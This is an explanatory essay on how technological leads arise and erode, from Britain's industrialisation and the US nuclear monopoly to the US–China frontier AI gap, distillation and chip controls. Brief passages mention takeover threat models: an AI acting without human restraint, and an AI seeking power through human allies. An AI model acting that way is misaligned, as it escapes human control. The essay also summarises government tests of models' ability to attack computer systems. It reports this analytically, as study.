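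Those two percentages must be based on different ways of converting yen into dollars. With half the population and 85 percent of the income per person, Japan's economy would have been about 43 percent as large as America's. The higher figure probably reflects a strong yen. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy. But Ding is trying to explain which country leads in productivity, and a smaller country can lead. Slow computerisation remains a possible reason why Japan didn't, alongside the failed reforms.

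Ding also tested part of the theory on a larger group of countries and found that those with a broader base of software engineering skills computerised more. This supports the link between skills and adoption, but it doesn't test the further claim that adoption decides which great power rises, because so few countries have been great powers.

A theory is easy to fit to a handful of cases after the fact. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note in the roundtable that Ding doesn't specify in advance which kinds of training work well. Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only once it has spread. Ding accepts that forecasting is difficult but points to methods for spotting early signs, such as counting how many fields of technology mention an invention in their patents. Drezner also thinks the theory neglects politics, since it doesn't explain why some governments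 build the right institutions and others don't. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills, but leaves the question open.

Ding also told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking how technology enabled Britain to lead in productivity, supposing that technology was the driving force. He said he wasn't offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

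### How success can hold a leader back

A leader can also lose its position because it is good at the older technology. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon set out this idea in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) to explain why economic leadership passes from one country to another, as it did from the Netherlands to Britain.

A simplified version of their model shows the mechanism. Suppose a worker in the leading country makes ten units of cloth a day by the old method, thanks to long experience, and earns $10. A worker in the follower country makes five units and earns $5, so cloth costs $1 a unit to make in both countries. Then somebody invents a new method. Beginners in either country can make seven units a day with it, and will eventually make 20 as they gain experience.

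| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | $10 | $5 |
| Cost per unit, old method | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost per unit, new method at first | $1.43 | $0.71 |

The leader's firms would lose money by switching, so they keep the old method. The follower's firms switch at once because wages there are low and their workers have little experience with the old method to give up. As those workers learn the new method, their output per worker passes the leader's 10 units and heads towards 20, so the follower overtakes the leader even though both countries knew about the new method from the start.

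In this model, the leading country loses its lead only under certain conditions. If beginners could make 12 units a day with the new method, the leader would switch immediately and probably stay ahead. It would also stay ahead if its workers' experience carried over to the new method. The model also assumes that what one firm learns soon benefits its neighbours. If a firm could keep the benefit to itself, it might accept early losses for later profits, and firms in the leading country could better afford those losses.

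The low-wage part of the argument fits Germany's challenge to Britain better than America's. American workers earned more than British ones for much of the nineteenth century, so a rank model more easily explains why their employers chose labour-saving machines. The other part, that old investments make a new method less attractive, fits both countries. It also resembles David's account of electricity, in which owners of good steam-powered factories had the least reason to rebuild.

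Writers on development often use "leapfrogging" in a weaker sense, as Fink and colleagues do, to mean skipping a stage of technology, such as building mobile networks without first laying telephone lines. Skipping a stage can help a poor country catch up, but it doesn't put that country ahead of the leader in income or in the ability to invent.

### Long leads over countries that could not adopt

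In the country cases, leads eroded against rivals with engineers, capital, and governments that could buy or copy foreign machines. Britain's lead in spinning over such rivals lasted 20 or 30 years. Leads lasted far longer over countries that lacked some or all of these things, so industrial countries could still dominate much of the world for a century or more.

In the draft of their study, Comin and Hobijn estimate that countries in sub-Saharan Africa adopted steam and motor ships 24 years later than the average country, and the telegraph 30 years later. In an earlier paper, they found that the speed of adoption depended most on a country's education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it had adopted the technologies that came before.

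The last of these helps to explain why the same countries were repeatedly late. A country without a power grid can do little with electric motors or, later, computers. Comin and colleagues found that countries ranked in much the same order across technologies. Colonial rule may have made the delays worse, because it took decisions about schools, trade and industry away from the people who would have gained from catching up. If so, some of the long lags were a result of conquest as well as a cause of it.

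Some countries that started behind later caught up. Until the late 1860s, for example, Japan was about as far behind in steamships as Latin America. It then industrialised under a new government and adopted the inventions of the later nineteenth century about as quickly as other industrial countries. In 1870, its income per person was 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries. By 1980, it was 126 percent of that average.

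South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore made a similar change later and faster. They had often adopted technologies from before 1950 even later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted those from after 1950 about as soon as the rich countries did. Latin American countries, by contrast, adopted the older technologies sooner than average and the newer ones later than average.

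## What makes a lead decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable one project to achieve "complete world domination". Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution fell short of this. It lasted for decades, but even at the height of its power Britain could not dictate to France or the United States.

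The definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom asks separately whether it would form a *singleton*, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. Political scientists call the world today anarchic because no authority stands above states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage from AI could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy.

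How large an advantage the holder needs depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be today. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the holder might also need to be safe from every present and future attack.

### Market, military and economic dominance

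A company can dominate a market without being able to dominate anything else. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, but governments decide which countries it may sell them to. Bostrom notes that a government could also tax a leading AI company heavily, break it up or seize it.

*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes a dissenting view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Grace adds that AI systems could do most of the world's work without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different owners controlled different copies.

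Military superiority is closer to what Bostrom means, but the United States has had the world's strongest armed forces since the Cold War and still can't dictate to Russia. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. China had about 400 warheads in 2020. A first strike that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave four, and few governments would accept the loss of four cities. Submarines make even that success rate hard to reach. Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that these vessels can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is of little use because seawater blocks it.

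A country whose rival holds what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage might grow poorer relative to that rival for decades, while its own nuclear weapons kept it safe from conquest.

### How soon rivals followed

Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important for military reasons or prestige. The gaps between the two countries are approximate because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

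| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
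| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Other countries took longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. But a power that wants to dominate the world has to worry about its nearest rival first, so the short gaps matter most.

Bostrom then compared these gaps with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition took days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish it before the next one started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate. If it took months or a few years, either could happen.

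Two projects can also be in the transition at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months before the follower. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and then very fast for the last three. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months from the fast phase.

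Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on how fast the transition would be, which we can't infer from the historical gaps. The gaps also measure only how long a lead lasted, not how much power it gave the leader. China kept the secret of making silk for more than two thousand years, far longer than any lead in the table, but the secret never brought it close to world domination.

### Four conditions

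For a lead to settle who dominates whom, four things have to be true:

- The gap makes a very large difference to what the leader can do.
- The leader can turn it into usable power before rivals close it.
- Rivals can't offset it by other means.
- The leader is willing to use it.

Silk does not meet the first of these conditions. Bostrom's definition requires only the first three, because it covers a power that could dominate the world but chooses not to.

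### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It could destroy the centre of a city with one aircraft, so its lead in destructive power was large.

The United States took most of its four-year nuclear monopoly to turn the bomb into usable military power. It had only two bombs at the end of 1945. A war plan from August 1945, apparently a bluff, named 20 Soviet cities as targets for 20 to 30 bombs. Highly trained technicians had to assemble each early bomb by hand, and a more practical design did not enter the stockpile until March 1949, five months before the first Soviet test. There were no long-range missiles, so bombers would also have had to get through Soviet air defences.

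The Soviet Union could offset the American nuclear monopoly with its army. A commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have made it surrender, and it could have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The monopoly also did not deter the Soviet Union from starting a blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

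Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly. According to the forum post *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a nuclear strike on Moscow because he thought a later war would be worse. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons. The American government chose to negotiate. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given up the monopoly and put uranium mining and nuclear technology under a United Nations agency, with no vetoes for the great powers. Stalin refused, knowing that other countries could easily outvote him.

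Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or could have built, a decisive military advantage in these years and for some time afterwards. The stockpiles provide some support for this view.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |

The best opportunity may therefore have come just after the monopoly ended, when the United States had about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. By 1960 the American lead had grown from about 300 warheads to 17,000, but it was less useful because the Soviet Union had far more weapons to retaliate with than before.

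American restraint is weak evidence about how a future leader would behave. Dominating the Soviet Union would probably have meant killing millions of people. Bostrom argues that a country able to disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to do so. He also thinks an AI system acting on its own might lack some of the things that hold people back, such as aversion to risk and fear of betrayal by fellow conspirators.

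The atomic bomb had a different effect on Japan, which was already losing a war and had no bomb of its own to retaliate with. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that it mattered a great deal who got the bomb first in the Second World War. He is less sure that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

The history of the hydrogen bomb is consistent with his doubt. The United States tested a fusion device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion nine months later. Bostrom's figure of 36 months for the lead runs to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. Either way, the lead gave the United States little new leverage, because the 1952 device was far too big for an aircraft to carry and the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs that could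 destroy cities.

### HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. It was faster and better armoured, and it made every existing battleship obsolete. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) found that Germany copied the ship within three to five years.

Germany managed this despite having only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships. Its navy had known since 1903 that a battleship of this kind was coming, but its yards kept working on older designs until late 1905, partly because Admiral Tirpitz feared costlier ships would lose him political support. Yet by 1911 German companies were making turbines as good as British ones. Krupp, the steelmaker, produced six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. When the fleets fought at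 Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

Britain could not defeat Germany with one new battleship. It needed a fleet of them, which took years to build, and by making older battleships obsolete it had also lost much of the advantage of having more of those than Germany. The Royal Navy was still the larger force at Jutland because Britain had built more of the new ships. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar view of AI, in which military strength will depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones.

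### Conquest in the Americas

Colonial conquest provides the clearest cases of decisive leads. People in Europe and the Middle East had used wheeled vehicles for about 5,000 years before Europeans brought them to the Americas. The Spaniards also had steel weapons, guns, horses and ocean-going ships. Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru each had a few hundred men when they began conquering empires of millions of people.

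Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about how much of this was due to technology. Some pointed out that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which local people had no immunity, and had help from large numbers of the empires' enemies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that an AI system trying to take power could also work through human allies. His point about allies is fair, but it doesn't show that the Spaniards' weapons would have been enough without the epidemics.

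The conquests met all four conditions. The Spaniards arrived with advantages they could use immediately and were eager to use, while the Aztecs and Incas had no time to make or buy anything similar. Given more time, a weaker country could sometimes offset a European lead without matching European industry. Ethiopia, for example, bought modern rifles and artillery and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. These leads were also decisive only against particular opponents. Spain's European rivals had steel, guns and ships too, so conquering two empires did not let Spain dominate them.

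### Why armies adopt at different speeds

The second condition depends on armed forces as well as inventors. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much money adoption takes and how much it has to reorganise.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies have used them well. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation, so the main obstacles are money and technical ability. Suicide bombing is cheap, but militant groups with long-established ways of fighting adopted it more slowly than newer groups did.

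If money is the main obstacle to adopting a technology, a rich leader has an advantage until the price falls. Past success can make adoption harder when the obstacle is reorganisation, because officers who built their careers on old methods may resist new ones. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany organised its forces around fast armoured attacks and used them to defeat France in 1940.

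*Engines of Power* (2021) applies this thinking to general-purpose technologies. It argues that "military AI" is many applications with different requirements, just as navies had to make different changes to use searchlights and wireless telegraphy. It also extends Ding's argument about slow adoption and broad engineering skill to armed forces. Some effects could still come early, since an army could probably start using a tool for finding software flaws much sooner than it could reorganise its divisions around autonomous vehicles.

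### Jet engines and algorithms

Horowitz has also written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. Gilli and Gilli think this was true in 1906 but is no longer true of the most advanced weapons. They debated this with Horowitz in *Correspondence* (2019).

Their argument is based on complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, and the tolerances are tiny. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

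Stolen designs help a country only if it has a great deal of absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Much of the knowledge that designs leave out is tacit, meaning that engineers have learned it by experience and can't fully write it down. The United States lost some of its own tacit knowledge, and needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads after most of the people who had made it left.

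Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China's military budget grew roughly tenfold between 1991 and 2017, and trade and computer espionage gave it access to foreign technology on a scale Germany never had. Gilli and Gilli judged that China's J-20 was still inferior after twenty years of work. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they added that China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

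This compares one old weapon with one new one, so part of the difference may be that battleships are easier to copy than aircraft. China has also made progress since 2019. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* even says that it has caught up with the West or passed it. The article quotes a Pakistani officer on his air force's victories over India, but this is weak evidence about stealth fighters because Pakistan flew an older type of Chinese jet.

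If Gilli and Gilli are right, they have explained why a lead lasts, but a lead must do more than last to be decisive. The F-22 had no equal for years, yet the United States did not come to dominate China. Gilli and Gilli note that a rival who cannot build a weapon can often cancel its benefit with countermeasures such as air defences.

Kyle Dotterrer, an army captain writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks leads in AI will be much shorter than leads in nuclear weapons. The physics of the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built one because governments can restrict enriched uranium. The main ideas in AI are also public, but he considers chips far harder to control than uranium. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks.

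A trained model also differs from a jet engine in that a thief can copy it perfectly and run it without knowing how its developers trained it. Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge therefore applies only weakly to stolen models.

The difficulty of adopting AI matters more once an army tries to build a model into a weapon. According to Gilli and Gilli, software engineering already causes most of the delays in advanced weapons, so we can't assume that AI will be easy to use because it is software. Dotterrer agrees that adapting a general model to a military task takes tacit knowledge that doesn't spread the way algorithms do. Ships and aircraft that may lose contact with a data centre also need hardware on board that can run the model. Dotterrer therefore expects the advantage to go to whichever country fields new models fastest, even if another country built them.

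## How far behind the followers in frontier AI are, and why they stay close

A historian can measure a lead in battleships by comparing the dates when two navies launched similar ships. AI models are harder to compare because one may be better at mathematics and another at writing software. Researchers therefore combine each model's results on many tests into one score and measure how long followers take to match the leader's score.

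### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines benchmarks using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that every model has a level of ability, θ, and every task a level of difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

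CAISI estimates model abilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On this scale, a model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability and 88 percent of those two units easier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the seven-month average for Chinese models, also combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best score that any Chinese model has reached and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. No American model had beaten that by more than a point until 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. The lag was seven and a half months.

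The lag then grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. Suppose one had released a model on 2 December that scored 148.5. It would have beaten every American model from before GPT-5, which came out in August, so the lag would have dropped to just under four months. With a score of 149.5, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5 and to everything else American developers released before 18 November, and the lag would have been two weeks. A difference of one point, less than the index's margin of error, would have changed the lag by more than three months. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that lags are hard to estimate because developers release models weeks or months apart, so outsiders see progress in jumps.

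An average of the lag over several years is more reliable than the figure for any one day. Since 2023, China's lag on Epoch AI's index has ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

### The lag during 2026

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the lag of open-weight models is a fair guide to China's. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. That rule was more lenient than the earlier study's, so the result doesn't mean that Chinese developers had nearly halved their lag. If the open-weight model had needed a strictly higher score, the average lag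 would have been six months.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the newest American model, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A technology executive quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* expected the gap to disappear soon. Also in July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within hours became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

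A week after the launch, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3's ability to attack computer systems. One part used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Another part simulated an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

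These results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on one benchmark, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the lead had disappeared. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, published by Dagens PS, reports that the UK institute's estimate of four to seven months also came from cyber tasks. Both findings could be right if American models had improved so quickly at hacking that a lag of a few months meant a large gap in ability.

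Most estimates from the autumn are longer. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* still gave a range of three to six months. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. On an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026) reported that at the end of November Anthropic estimated its lead over the large Chinese developers at six to 12 months.

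Most of these figures fall between four and nine months. The lag may have shortened in the summer and lengthened again in the autumn, but changes in the tests and the timing of releases could explain much of that change.

### Why one model can look both close and far behind

The choice of tests alone can change the measured lag by half a year. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which picked its tests before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. The table shows some of CAISI's scores.

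| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No, but a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

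DeepSeek's model comes within seven points on the public tests and trails by more than 30 on the others. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. But part of the pattern arises because scores have a ceiling. When the best model scores 100 percent on a test, as GPT-5.5 does in mathematics, the test can't show how much better it might be on harder problems.

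The size of the gap also depends on the task. CAISI (2025) tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it slightly ahead of GPT-5 in one mathematics contest and within a point of it on a broad test of knowledge. But it scored only 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. A user who needed help with mathematics might reasonably have concluded that China had caught up, but a security agency would not have.

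Arena's leaderboard instead ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers and choose the one they prefer. Votes are useful evidence of what customers like, but a voter may not notice a flaw in a program that looks good. K3 could therefore win the votes on coding and still fail at long tasks where one mistake ruins the result.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but developers may finish them months earlier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes internal measurements that companies rarely share. Its charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic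 had released. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased model of its own two weeks earlier.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in August and releases it in November, and a Chinese developer finishes and releases an equally good one the following May. An index based on release dates would show a lag of six months, but the true lag is nine. If both developers kept their models private for three months, the delays would cancel out. ChinaTalk thinks they don't, because Chinese companies tend to release models quickly, and estimates that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead.

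A month's lag also represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The evaluation group METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this second acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

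But "twice as fast" depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer. A ten-point rise on an index might be a small practical improvement at one level and a large one at another.

### What followers learn through distillation

Leading developers' models get many of their newest abilities from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever worked. This takes a lot of computing power. American companies now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. A follower that distils a leader's model can skip much of the trial and error because it trains directly on answers that already work.

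Training a model on a stronger model's output can work well. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Bringing a large model to the frontier takes far more data, and Chinese companies appear to have collected such data on a large scale. Toner told the Senate in April that Anthropic had linked three Chinese companies to more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with its models. In September, Anthropic reported that five companies had gathered over 180 million messages in five months.

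CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains why American companies find it hard to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Guarding the weights doesn't help, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. Distilling also saves the developer's scarce chips, since the American company's computers produce the data. And once one Chinese developer has distilled a model and published the result, the others can distil from that.

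The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and decided for itself which traffic looked like distillation. They also don't measure how much the resulting models gained. But some evidence comes from Chinese academic and industry papers, reviewed in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). These papers describe distilling leading models, mainly to acquire step-by-step reasoning.

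People also dispute how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that unauthorised distillation produces models that look comparable on selected benchmarks but lack the original's full performance. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 fit that description, though a developer could produce the same pattern just by tuning its model to public tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that the claim that distilled models fall short was true until recently but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skill of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

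Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. According to another report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both reports could be true. His technical point is right about a student model trained only to imitate, because it has no example to follow beyond its teacher. The student could still overtake the teacher if its developer added successful research of its own.

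American companies have begun working together to counter distillation. Fudan University in Shanghai describes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, a body they founded with Microsoft to promote safety. Fudan notes that the forum's published agenda did not include this role. Anthropic and OpenAI also hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

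A cut of that size may still leave distillers with a useful number of messages. The 180 million messages came to about 36 million a month, and 1 percent of that is 360,000. In three months at that rate, distillers would collect more than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Fewer messages should hurt developers of frontier models, but Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

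Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding skills less than its other skills. When an American model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action, and the tests show which ones worked. A follower can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. ChinaTalk notes that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure came from one company, MiniMax, whose campaign focused on this kind of work. Chinese models are also closest to American ones in coding.

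### Other ways to stay close

Distillation is only one way followers benefit from the leader's work. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Epoch AI notes that ideas also pass between AI companies through gossip, job changes and public information, as in other industries. Knowing that something is possible can also help. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister did.

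DeepSeek's founder, for example, learned from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 which problem was worth working on, something he couldn't have learned from a training method alone. At the time he was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and a source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

The cost of repeating an old achievement also falls quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability costs less than a quarter as much after seven months. The estimate covers the cost of running models, but training also gets cheaper, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Followers can also buy some training materials for less. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest datasets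 and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply a few months later.

Staff movement probably helps China less than it helped Belgium and the United States when British mechanics emigrated. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and can offer researchers fewer chips for their experiments. A few returning experts can still bring important knowledge, as the former ASML engineers in China did, but most of the movement is away from China.

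Ideas also flow from China to the United States. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish methods for getting more out of each chip, and American companies can use them. According to ChinaTalk, American innovations far outnumber these. If so, China still gains more from the exchange, because it has more to learn.

### Chips, money and secrecy

Chinese developers could read every American paper and still lack the computers to use what they learned. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, while Parrack estimates nine times. Such estimates differ partly because some compare whole countries and others compare only the leading companies, and partly because analysts treat chips that Chinese companies rent abroad differently.

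Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet Chinese developers continue to produce competitive models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company with too few chips can reserve most of them for one important model, but that leaves fewer for testing new ideas or for serving customers once the model is finished. RAND also criticises American officials for taking months to close gaps in the rules, but thinks the controls have slowed China substantially.

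Chinese companies have got round the controls by buying smuggled chips and renting chips abroad. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu then delayed its releases and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. These reports suggest the new rules had some effect, although a company may also delay a model for reasons it doesn't want to admit.

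China's own chips could eventually weaken the controls. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to Huawei's chips so that it depends less on Nvidia. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that extra power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

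Secrecy also slows followers, mainly by making them repeat the leader's research. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its work, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy also makes a lead harder for governments and the public to measure.

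### How far behind China would be on its own

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China trails by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow the United States. The calculation starts with an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

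IFP then uses experiments such as DeepSeek's to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. This leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what the indexes show. Saif Khan, a researcher quoted in the Hindustan Times article, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together shorten the lag by slightly more than 6.5 months.

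The estimate is sensitive to the compute ratio. If capability depends on how many times compute doubles, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and each adds a little over three months to the lag. With a ninefold advantage, the lag without distillation would be about ten months instead of 13, and distillation would need to shorten it by only three or four months to match the lag that the indexes show.

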